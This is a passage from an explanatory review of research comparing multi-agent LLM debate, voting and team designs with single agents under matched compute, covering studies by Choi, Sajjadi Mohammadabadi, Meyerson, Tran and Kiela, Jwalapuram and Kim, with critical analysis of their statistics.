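In a debate, each agent first answers alone. It then reads the other agents' answers and revises its own, usually over several rounds, and the system takes a vote at the end. Debate is meant to let agents with good reasons persuade the others.

Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

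Take five such agents that all read each other's answers. On average three of the five answers are right, so the average new weights are 6 and 4, and the expected belief in the right answer is still 60%. A particular debate can go either way. Five right answers would raise the belief to 80%, and five wrong ones would lower it to 30%. The theorem says that these movements cancel on average. If $p_t$ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round $t$, then

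$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{all beliefs after round } t-1] = p_{t-1}$$

A process with this property is a martingale. The result requires that each agent receives responses from agents that have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as it does. Identical agents that all receive each other's responses meet this requirement.

The agents in the model count answers without weighing the reasons for them, which is a serious omission if an agent with a wrong answer can recognise a good argument. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, however, the average accuracy of real agents stayed roughly flat from round to round. They also tested a version in which an agent that had once given the right answer kept it from then on. Accuracy then no longer stayed flat, and debate did better than voting, but this version required the answer key.

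### When debate lowers accuracy

If persuasion does work better in one direction than the other, its effect depends on how accurate the agents already are. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives the point at which it turns harmful. Let $a$ be the chance that a round of debate corrects a wrong agent, and $b$ the chance that it talks a right agent out of its answer. If a share $p$ of the agents is right before the round, the expected share afterwards is

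$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the change:

$$p' - p = a - (a+b)p$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is above the conformity threshold,

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the threshold is 75%. Debate is three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one, but it still lowers accuracy that starts above 75%, because right agents then outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one. Accuracy that starts at 80% falls to 78% after one round and 76.8% after two. Accuracy that starts at 60% rises to 66% and then 69.6%. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to the threshold.

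The derivation treats $a$ and $b$ as constants, although a right agent is presumably easier to persuade to switch when it is alone than when three others agree with it. If each agent simply copies a randomly chosen peer, then $a = p$ and $b = 1-p$, and the expected accuracy stays the same whatever its starting value. Gains and losses cancel in the same way in Choi and colleagues' theorem. To do better, agents need some way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, if accounting software rejects most changes that would break a correct entry, $b$ may fall to 0.01, and the threshold rises to 97%.

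The threshold applies to the accuracy of individual agents, but debate can also make voting less effective. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. Once agents have read each other's answers, their votes are no longer independent, so voting corrects fewer errors. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A person who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would be misled far more often by the debate, which also uses many more tokens.

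### When messages carry new evidence

Debate has a stronger case when agents know different things. With $Y$ again standing for the right answer, let $X_0$ be the evidence that every agent has and $X_1, \dots, X_n$ the evidence private to each agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that messages can add information about $Y$ only if

$$I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_n \mid X_0) > 0$$

The condition requires that the agents' private evidence, taken together, contain information about the answer that the shared evidence does not. If every agent has the same prompt and no other source, the condition fails. Discussion may still help a real model by making it do more computation, but a single agent could use the same computation to think longer or sample more answers.

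A small puzzle shows why the private evidence has to be taken together. Three agents each hold one random bit, and the answer is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. If the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. The first agent knows only its own bit, so it has to guess, because the other two bits are equally likely to contain an odd or even number of 1s. Two agents who pool their bits still have to guess, because the answer depends on the third bit, but all three bits together determine it.

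Voting is useless here because each agent is right half the time, and so is a majority of their guesses. The agents can solve the puzzle by sending each other the bits, but they learn nothing from exchanging guesses made by tossing a coin. Several agents have an advantage over one only while something, such as access rules or a context limit, keeps a single agent from getting all the evidence, as with a database that only one subagent can open.

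Real agents may also fail to share what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a choice among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly in 92.5% of cases. The five agents chose correctly in 18.2% of cases after debating and 7.7% when they voted without discussion, while guessing would give 25%. All five agents mentioned both of their extra criteria in only 6% of cases.

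The messages may not have caused the gain over voting. When the experiment replaced them with text from other cases, accuracy was 24.8%, higher than with the real messages. The test used a small model and a task built to mislead it, so stronger models may share evidence better. Still, it shows that giving agents different evidence to discuss does not ensure that they discuss it.

### A million steps with a vote at each

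The best result for voting comes from a task with none of these difficulties. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small language model, solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A different agent handled each move. Each agent received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

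For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. The size of the lead matters more than the number of votes. If two answers compete and each independent vote is right with probability $p$, an answer that leads by $k$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the same formula for a fixed group of voters. If each agent is right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority and a 2–0 majority are both right 84% of the time.

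Over a million moves, a small increase in the required lead greatly raises the chance of a faultless run. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues observed for answers of ordinary length, a faultless run is practically impossible without voting. The chance is about 35% with a required lead of two votes and 99.9% with a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

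The run finished without an error. Most moves needed only the first three votes, although one took 18 rounds. The system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. In an analysis of the first two votes on every move, discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them reduced the number of moves on which both votes were wrong. Some moves were still unusually hard for no apparent reason, so the errors were not fully independent.

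Several features of the task made this possible. Each move had one right answer under the supplied strategy, so software could compare votes by exact match. The experimenters could also check sample moves in advance to measure the error rate and choose the required lead. Each handoff had to include little more than the position of the disks, so the contexts stayed short. Voting on longer sequences of moves would have been much less practical. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if each move is right 99% of the time, giving every agent 500 moves instead of one raises the cost more than a hundredfold, because whole sequences rarely match.

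The agents also had little to decide. Each made one model call and stopped, so the system was closer to a workflow than to a team of agents that choose their own actions. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known plan without making mistakes.

That choice helps explain why resampling one model worked so well here and so badly for Li and Hai. In a check of 10,000 random moves, two runs of gpt-4.1-mini never both got the same move wrong, so most of its errors were random and another sample would correct them. But a model that has learned a common misconception will usually repeat it. If a model tends to misread a bank's fee codes, for example, voting should help more with copying a ledger balance than with deciding whether a missing €30 is a bank fee.

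## Experiments on question answering with equal computation

Five agents that debate a question for two rounds make ten model calls. If the debate is more accurate than a single answer from one agent, the messages between the agents may have helped, or the nine extra calls may have been enough on their own. A vote among five independent answers can also raise accuracy without any messages, so comparing the debate with a single answer doesn't show whether the messages helped.

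### How many samples a debate is worth

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a method for fairer comparisons, Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation (PACE). Part of it works out how many independent samples cost as many tokens as a debate. Suppose one sample reads a prompt of $c$ tokens and writes an answer of $\ell$ tokens. In a debate of $T$ rounds, each of $K$ agents does the same in every round. From the second round on, it also reads the $K-1$ answers that its peers gave in the round before. The total is

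$$KT(c+\ell) + (T-1)K(K-1)\ell$$

Dividing by the cost of one sample gives the equivalent number of samples:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

where $r = \ell/(c+\ell)$ is the answer's share of a sample's tokens. With five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, this is $10 + 20 \times 0.5 = 20$ samples. A third round raises it to 35, or to 52.5 if every agent rereads all the messages from all earlier rounds. The formula counts tokens read and tokens written alike, although providers usually charge more for the latter, so equal tokens need not mean equal bills.

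The token counts often don't need to match exactly. If a baseline that uses fewer tokens does at least as well as the debate, the debate has no advantage at the number of tokens it used. A higher score for the debate shows an advantage only if the baseline used at least as many tokens.

Choi and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of questions. Averaged over both models and all seven sets, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote over five answers 74.7%, and a two-round debate among five agents 71.5%. Debate therefore looks helpful when compared with a single answer, which it beats by 4.5 percentage points, but not when compared with the vote, which beats it by about three. The vote also takes less computation, because it uses only the answers that the debaters give before they debate.

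About two-thirds of debate's average deficit, however, comes from one set of arithmetic problems, on which Qwen scored 81.4% alone, 99.0% with voting and 76.0% with debate. On the other six sets, voting led debate by only about one point. Longer debates did worse on average, with Qwen falling from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. When each agent kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, Qwen's two-round average rose to 76.3%, slightly below its 76.9% with voting.

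Debate did beat voting in one test with assigned roles. On medical questions, a team whose roles included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% with a vote. On school mathematics, a team whose roles included a mathematician and a programmer scored 80.3% with debate and 93.7% with a vote.

### Equal budgets for thinking

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela instead gave every system the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers. Prompts and final answers did not count toward the budget.

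The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two tests that require a model to combine several facts. Each MuSiQue question required four facts. The published prompts contain the question but no documents, so the models had to answer from memory. The experiments covered three model families: Qwen3, Google's Gemini 2.5 (Flash and Pro), and a version of Llama trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1.

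The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while each of the five kinds of team divided it among its agents. In the sequential team, a planner broke the question into steps and a different agent carried out each step. In the subtask team, agents worked on separate parts in parallel. The role team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate team, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, a judge chose among independent answers. The table gives the average accuracy across both tests and all four models.

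| Thinking budget | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

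At 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat the single agent, and debate leads by 8 points. Tran and Kiela give this row little weight because the models can hardly reason in so few tokens. The teams also did not always stay within the budget. On MuSiQue, Google's software reported an average of 310 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro's debate team and 84 for the single agent. The two openly available models did stay within the budget, and debate's lead with them averages only 2.2 points.

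The single agent has the highest average at budgets of 500 tokens and above. The teams nearly catch up at 10,000 tokens by using more of the budget, which was a maximum, not a fixed amount. On FRAMES, Qwen3 scored 26.3% with about 1,300 thinking tokens as a single agent, and 27.1% with about 4,900 in the role team.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main exception. On MuSiQue, its debate team beat the single agent at every budget, for instance by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. On FRAMES, its ensemble was narrowly ahead at the two largest budgets. Tran and Kiela suspect that the way tokens are counted explains these results. Google's software treats the thinking budget as a guide, and the visible reasoning from a single call stops growing long before the budget runs out, whereas a team makes several calls and gets visible reasoning from each. At 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the single agent produced an estimated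 390 tokens of visible reasoning per question, and the debate team about 1,740.

They therefore tried a prompt that told the single agent to consider ambiguities and alternative readings before answering. At 5,000 tokens, this raised its score to 45.5%, closing most of the gap. But at 10,000 tokens, debate scored 45.8% and the two single-agent versions scored 42.8% and 43.6%, and neither single-agent confidence interval overlaps debate's. This appears to conflict with the paper's claim that the single agent was best, or statistically level with the best, at every budget above 100 tokens. The intervals look unreliable, though, since debate's 45.8% lies outside its own interval of 46.1% to 47.7%.

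In a further comparison with no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest model tested, scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequential team.

A single agent and a team can get similar scores but make different mistakes. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions at a budget of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a sequential team. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. This helped when the single agent had explored too little, but at other times the team drifted from the question.

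### Damaging the reasoning

In their test with random tokens, Tran and Kiela used Qwen3 on MuSiQue and replaced part of the model's reasoning after the model had written it and before it gave an answer. A sequential team overtook a single agent in this test.

With intact reasoning, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential team 22.9%. With 30% of the words replaced, the single agent scored 24.3% and the team 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team scored higher, at 22.5% compared with 20.0% for the single agent. The team also scored higher when 70% of the words were masked, but by only about one point. When 70% were deleted, the single agent still scored higher.

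The team's score hardly changed even at 70% replacement, probably because the damage affected each agent's reasoning but not the short outputs that the agents passed on. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that a written handoff can protect a result from a muddled chain of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about long documents. The test closest to a long, cluttered context inserted as many as 30 irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, and the single agent stayed ahead of the team throughout.

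### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also used PACE to re-examine nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 3.2 points below a single-pass answer and 4.2 points below baselines that sampled several answers or had a matched budget.

The two averages cover different sets of comparisons, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of sampling. In the five studies that report both a single-pass and a sampled baseline, sampling raised the single agent's accuracy by 3.6 points on average. Multi-agent systems beat the single-pass baseline in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 gains over a single pass were clearly larger than chance variation, so many of the 53 may have been due to chance.

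Multi-agent systems trailed sampled baselines by 5.1 points but budget-matched ones by only 1.2. The second figure comes from just two studies. In one of them, by Tran and Kiela, whether teams trail on average depends on what counts as a multi-agent system. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers the sequential team closer to one agent refining its own work. Leaving it out changes Tran and Kiela's average from 0.7 points against teams to 0.2 points in their favour, and the gains come from the 100-token budget.

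Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, and one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. The averages therefore describe this collection and cannot show how often multi-agent systems help in general. The audit itself is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and other researchers have had little time to check it.

The paper adds its own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a three-round debate among five agents scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982. With equal computation, the 95% interval for debate's accuracy minus voting's is −6.5 to +3.5 points, so debate could still have a small advantage. Voting on the debaters' first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points.

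In the test with four candidates and split evidence, debate did better than a vote among five agents. A comparison added after the main results gave the two methods nearly equal computation. A vote over 30 samples, each based on one agent's partial evidence, was right in 1.0% of cases, against 18.2% for debate. Voting is a weak baseline here because the partial evidence favours the wrong candidate, and extra votes make that choice more certain.

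When all five agents in the debate had named the wrong candidate, an agent changed its answer only 4.4% of the time. The single agent with all the evidence did far better and used 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used.

Most of the evidence so far, apart from Kim and colleagues' tests with tools, comes from short questions put to small models or to models that developers have since replaced. Short questions with short answers suit voting, because software can count identical answers and discard the rest without harm. They also require little context, so they barely test one of the main reasons for dividing a task, which is to keep each agent's context short. Most importantly, the agents answering these questions do not act on the world. If five agents each post a correction to the same ledger, voting afterwards does not undo the corrections.

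### Teams designed by software

A team of agents may perform poorly because it is badly designed, and several research groups have written programs that search for better designs. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six such programs, which automatically choose a team's agents or how they work together, with a baseline of self-consistency with five samples.

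They used four established tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), very hard mathematics (HLE-Maths), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Lite) and research questions over a fixed set of documents (BrowseComp-Plus). They also built a fifth test, a financial task designed to suit a team. The table compares self-consistency with the most accurate of the six programs on each test, all using GPT-5. Costs cover the whole test and include the search for a design.

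| Test | Self-consistency | Cost | Best automatic team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.4% | $46 | 87.0% | $39 |
| HLE-Maths | 33.9% | $116 | 38.2% | $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 57.1% | $286 | 56.0% | $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9% | $67 | 81.6% | $126 |
| Financial task | 57.0% | $478 | 63.0% | $910 |

The table makes the teams look better than they would in practice, because no program was best on every test and a developer would have to choose one in advance. The self-consistency baseline also has an advantage, because the paper reports its best score from several sets of runs. Some programs were very expensive for their results. MAS-Zero, for example, cost $637 on GPQA-Diamond and scored 86.8%, slightly below self-consistency, which cost $46.

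HLE-Maths is the clearest exception, even at lower cost. MAS-Orchestra, which trains an orchestrator to assign work, reached 37.6% with GPT-5 for $147. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, another program scored 34.5% for $249, while self-consistency scored 26.2% for $244. Each figure comes from a single run on 168 problems. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before a complex design helps. These results fit that explanation, but GPT-5 gained nothing from automatic teams on three of the other tests.

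### A team designed by experts

The financial task shows how much dividing the work well can matter. Each of its 588 problems gives about 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. Each investor has one unfinished trade, such as shares sold but not yet bought. The model must find the dates on which each investor could complete that trade and reach a target profit, then name the investor with the earliest or latest such date.

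The steps for each investor have to happen in order. The model looks up the prices of the finished trades, adds up the profit so far, works out the price needed to reach the target and scans the table for days with such a price. But one investor's calculation does not depend on another's until the final comparison.

In the experts' design, one agent reads the question and lists the investors, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant dates and prices, and a third calculates the profit and the required price using only what the second agent found. An ordinary Python program runs the investors' calculations in parallel and compares the resulting dates.

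This design raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% with self-consistency to 96.5%, for $555 instead of $478. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, improved from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the cost. GPT-4o barely improved, from 22.1% to 22.6%, because it made retrieval and calculation mistakes with every design.

The automatic programs mostly built their teams from general methods such as step-by-step reasoning, voting, self-criticism and debate. Each of these methods usually tackles the whole question, so combining them repeats the work instead of dividing it by investor. AFlow, which searches through possible workflows, produced 14 final designs across the five tests, and seven of them just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. On the financial task, MAS-Orchestra used only self-criticism and debate. In MAS-Zero, the agent that selected the final answer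 favoured the candidates listed first. Fewer than 15% of its choices came from the later rounds in which the program had searched for new designs.

The programs also had little chance to find the experts' division. The financial task had only 16 problems for testing candidate designs. One of the programs, ADAS, writes new designs as code, and to save money the experimenters cut its search from the usual 30 rounds to 10 for GPT-5. A longer search might have done better, although on GPQA-Diamond the accuracy of ADAS's designs often peaked early and then fell.

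The experts were given the form of every problem in advance, and their team had a Python program, which the self-consistency baseline lacked, to make the final comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore lists the result as a case of unmatched tools. A single agent with Python and the same list of steps might come close to 96.5%, but the study did not test one.

It is also unclear how much the shorter contexts helped. The paper describes more than 50,000 tokens of material in one place but estimates the average prompt at about 4,300 tokens in another. If the lower figure is right, shortening the context probably explains little of the gain. The expert design is also a workflow in Anthropic's sense, with its steps fixed in advance. Its success is good evidence that dividing this task by investor works, but not that agents could have found that division themselves.

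## Experiments on tasks that need tools

Teams are harder to compare with single agents on tasks that need tools, such as repairing software or searching company filings. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It is the journal version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, whose latest preprint covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of the five arrangements.

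The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken them all. The experiments tested nine models on four benchmarks, in 180 configurations, and eight of them on two more benchmarks, in another 80. Anthropic had retired the ninth, Claude Sonnet 3.7, by then. Every arrangement used the same prompts and tools.

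Finance-Agent consists of questions about company earnings and filings that take an expert 15 to 30 minutes to answer. PlanCraft tasks involve crafting a Minecraft item from a given inventory. BrowseComp-Plus questions require facts from several web pages, and Workbench covers office tasks such as scheduling and email. SWE-bench Verified involves fixing real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. The table gives average success rates, some of them calculated from the relative changes or per-model scores in the preprint.

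| Benchmark | Tasks | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 50 | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| PlanCraft | 100 | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 34.6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% | not stated |
| Workbench | 100 | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 51.1% |
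| Terminal-Bench | 20 | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 32.2% | 29.4% |

Kim and colleagues report these differences as relative changes, which look larger than percentage-point differences. They report the centralized team's rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on Finance-Agent as +80.8%, and the losses on PlanCraft range from 39% to 70%. Averaged over all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team, the change is −0.3%, so a developer who knew nothing about the task would have no reason to expect a gain from adding agents.

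### Two tasks, divided

The traces help explain the two extremes. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent in PlanCraft searched for the recipe, which calls for six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern. It moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall, which took three turns. The centralized team gave the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first subagent's job was a single instant lookup. The second had nothing to find out, because every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third did work the task needed, and the team used messages and tokens on the other two.

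On a finance question about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then searched the filings only superficially, and was still exploring sources one at a time in turns three to seven. The team divided the work among three subagents that didn't need to wait for one another: one on regulation and news, one on the filings, and one on the effects on operations. The orchestrator combined their findings.

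The same distinction explains why dividing the experts by investor worked so well in Jwalapuram and colleagues' financial task. It also fits the theory of handoffs, since the finance subagents brought in new information while the crafting subagents mostly passed on information every agent already had. But the iteration caps allowed the finance team several times as many calls as the single agent, and with more turns the single agent might have found some of what it missed.

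Kim and colleagues also tried to capture the difference in a score for "domain complexity", proposing that teams should stop helping above about 0.40. But the score doesn't separate Finance-Agent (0.407) from PlanCraft (0.419), both of which are just above that threshold. It could hardly serve as an independent predictor either, since one of its three components is how much teams were seen to lose on the benchmark. The better guide is whether the parts of a job can proceed without each other, though a developer has to judge that by looking at the job.

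### What the measures count

The study reports several measures of what coordination costs.

| Measure | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 285% | 263% | 515% |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.120 | 0.132 | 0.074 |
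| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Overhead is the number of extra turns as a share of the single agent's turns. With $T$ for turns,

$$O = \frac{T_{\text{multi}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}}$$

which for the centralized team is $(27.7 - 7.2)/7.2$, or 285%. Efficiency is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns, so the centralized team scores $0.463/(27.7/7.2) = 0.120$. Its success rate is almost the same as the single agent's, and the low efficiency comes entirely from the turns. Redundancy has two definitions in the preprint, one based on how similar the agents' outputs are and one on the share of subtasks that more than one agent performs.

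The budgets are less clearly matched than the description suggests. Kim and colleagues state that all systems used the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average. They also report that the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token as the centralized team. The two succeeded about equally often, so by that count the team must have used roughly three times as many tokens. That would make the losses on PlanCraft more striking and the gains on Finance-Agent less so.

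The preprint labels the table as covering six benchmarks, but the single agent's 46.6% success rate is its average over the original four. Its average over all six would be about 45.5%. The coordination measures therefore seem to come from the earlier version of the study, and the regression applies them unchanged to every benchmark.

### The 17-fold figure

Error amplification has two forms, and the gap between them is enormous. The task-level form divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

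$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{multi}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

Based on the success rates above, independent agents failed 18% more often than one agent, a failure-rate ratio of $0.630/0.534 = 1.18$. Kim and colleagues put the task-level range of this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates suggest lower ratios for the other teams, from 0.98 for the decentralized team to 1.03 for the hybrid.

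The trace-level form uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, and it produces the factor of 17.2 for independent agents. In a January 2026 post for Google Research, Kim and colleagues described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and wrote that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times. This cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, as many readers will have assumed, because the single agent already failed 53% of the time.

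The figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of wasted work. The same study records no coordination failures among independent agents, because they never communicate. Trace-level amplification also has no detectable effect on success once the regression controls for the other measures (p = 0.66).

The evidence better supports the more modest claim that errors spread where nothing checks them. Teams whose agents communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer on Finance-Agent, where an orchestrator can compare numbers. Independent agents made 4.6% more. Centralized teams were especially good at avoiding omissions, failing to use earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. Hybrid teams had the most trouble with coordination, in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

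But the independent team's collector only joined the outputs together, which few developers would do with a question that has one right answer. The result shows that leaving out a check hurts performance, not that agents need to talk to each other. Independent teams also didn't always do worse than a single agent. Among three newer models tested on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 fell from 45% alone to 35% with independent agents, but Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 40% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 36%.

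### Do more tools make teams worse?

Kim and colleagues also conclude that the overhead of a team hurts tasks with many tools the most. This is plausible because every agent needs the tool definitions in its context and has to track what the others have already changed, but there is little evidence for it.

The conclusion rests mainly on one term in the paper's regression, the product of efficiency and the number of tools, which has a coefficient of −0.096. Taken at face value, the negative sign means that more efficient arrangements do relatively worse on tasks with more tools. The single agent is by far the most efficient arrangement, so the term implies that it does relatively worse on these tasks, which is the opposite of the conclusion. The product of overhead and tools does have the expected sign, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The efficiency term is also not statistically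 significant when the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related (also p = 0.21).

The raw scores don't show the pattern either. Workbench has the most tools, 16, and the decentralized team did slightly better there than the single agent. Terminal-Bench has only two tools, and three of the four teams did worse than the single agent. Kim and colleagues cite the hybrid team's drop to 21% on Workbench as an example of overhead, but elsewhere they report that it scored only 1.2% below the single agent, which would be about 62%.

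### The 45% rule

The best-known practical advice from the study is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The number comes from two coefficients. In the regression, the effect of adding agents (on a logarithmic scale) is

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

where $z$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from its mean. This is positive for weak single agents, negative for strong ones, and zero at $z = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%.

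Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Across that interval, with the second coefficient held fixed, the crossing point ranges from 0.31 standard deviations below the mean to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient is statistically significant in the simple analysis (p = 0.004), but not when the analysis treats results from the same benchmark as related (p = 0.105).

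Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the saturation effect their most robust finding, because the single agent's success rate remains significant in the stricter test. But that coefficient is positive and shows only that all systems tend to score higher where a single agent scores higher, as they would on any easy benchmark. The threshold depends on a different coefficient, the interaction, which is not significant after the correction, as Yang and Shi (2026) also point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*

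Kim and colleagues tested the rule more directly on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench by comparing each of eight models working alone with the best of its four teams. The rule correctly predicted which would score higher in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 65% alone and 70% in a decentralized team.

Where the single agent is weak, that record is less impressive than it sounds. Each score comes from 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. If all the arrangements were equally good and their random errors were independent, the best of four teams would still score about 11 points above average. So we would expect the best team to show a gain even if teams made no difference. In the nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, the centralized team did better in five, tied in two and did worse in two.

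The rule holds up well for strong single agents, even when they are compared with the best of the four teams, which is a harder test. In the seven cases where the single agent scored 45% or more, it beat the centralized team every time and the best team six times. The evidence that strong agents gain little from added agents is therefore better than the evidence that weak agents gain much.

Some of the pattern may still come from how the gain is calculated. The single agent's score is the baseline, and it is also subtracted from the team's score to give the gain. An unlucky run for the single agent therefore lowers the baseline and raises the apparent gain, so noise alone produces a downward slope. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which limits gains when the baseline is high, and that gains when the baseline is low may come from extra computation.

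### What the model can predict

In January 2026, Kim and colleagues reported that their regression explained about 51% of the variation in success across 180 configurations. With SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench added, the figure fell to 37%, or 41% with a different measure of the models' ability. A four-parameter version that uses only a general intelligence score, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, almost as much as the 37% explained by the full model with 20 parameters.

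The other widely quoted result is that the regression picks the best arrangement 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a regression based only on the language model's capability. It was tested on held-out configurations from benchmarks already in the data, which the Google Research post describes as "unseen tasks". A prediction for GPT-5 on Workbench, for example, could have drawn on other models' results on Workbench. The regression is therefore useful to someone who wants to run a new model on a familiar task, but much less useful to a firm with a new task.

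It is doubtful that the equation can identify even the best agent setup. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but that team was never the best with any of the three models. The predicted score was 56% for all three, and the actual scores were 39% to 44%.

But those three models did gain from other kinds of team. With the best team, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 45% to 48%. Picking the best of four teams inflates the gains somewhat, but with 100 tasks, the two Gemini results are probably not just luck. They also fit the 45% rule fairly well.

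### A test with customers

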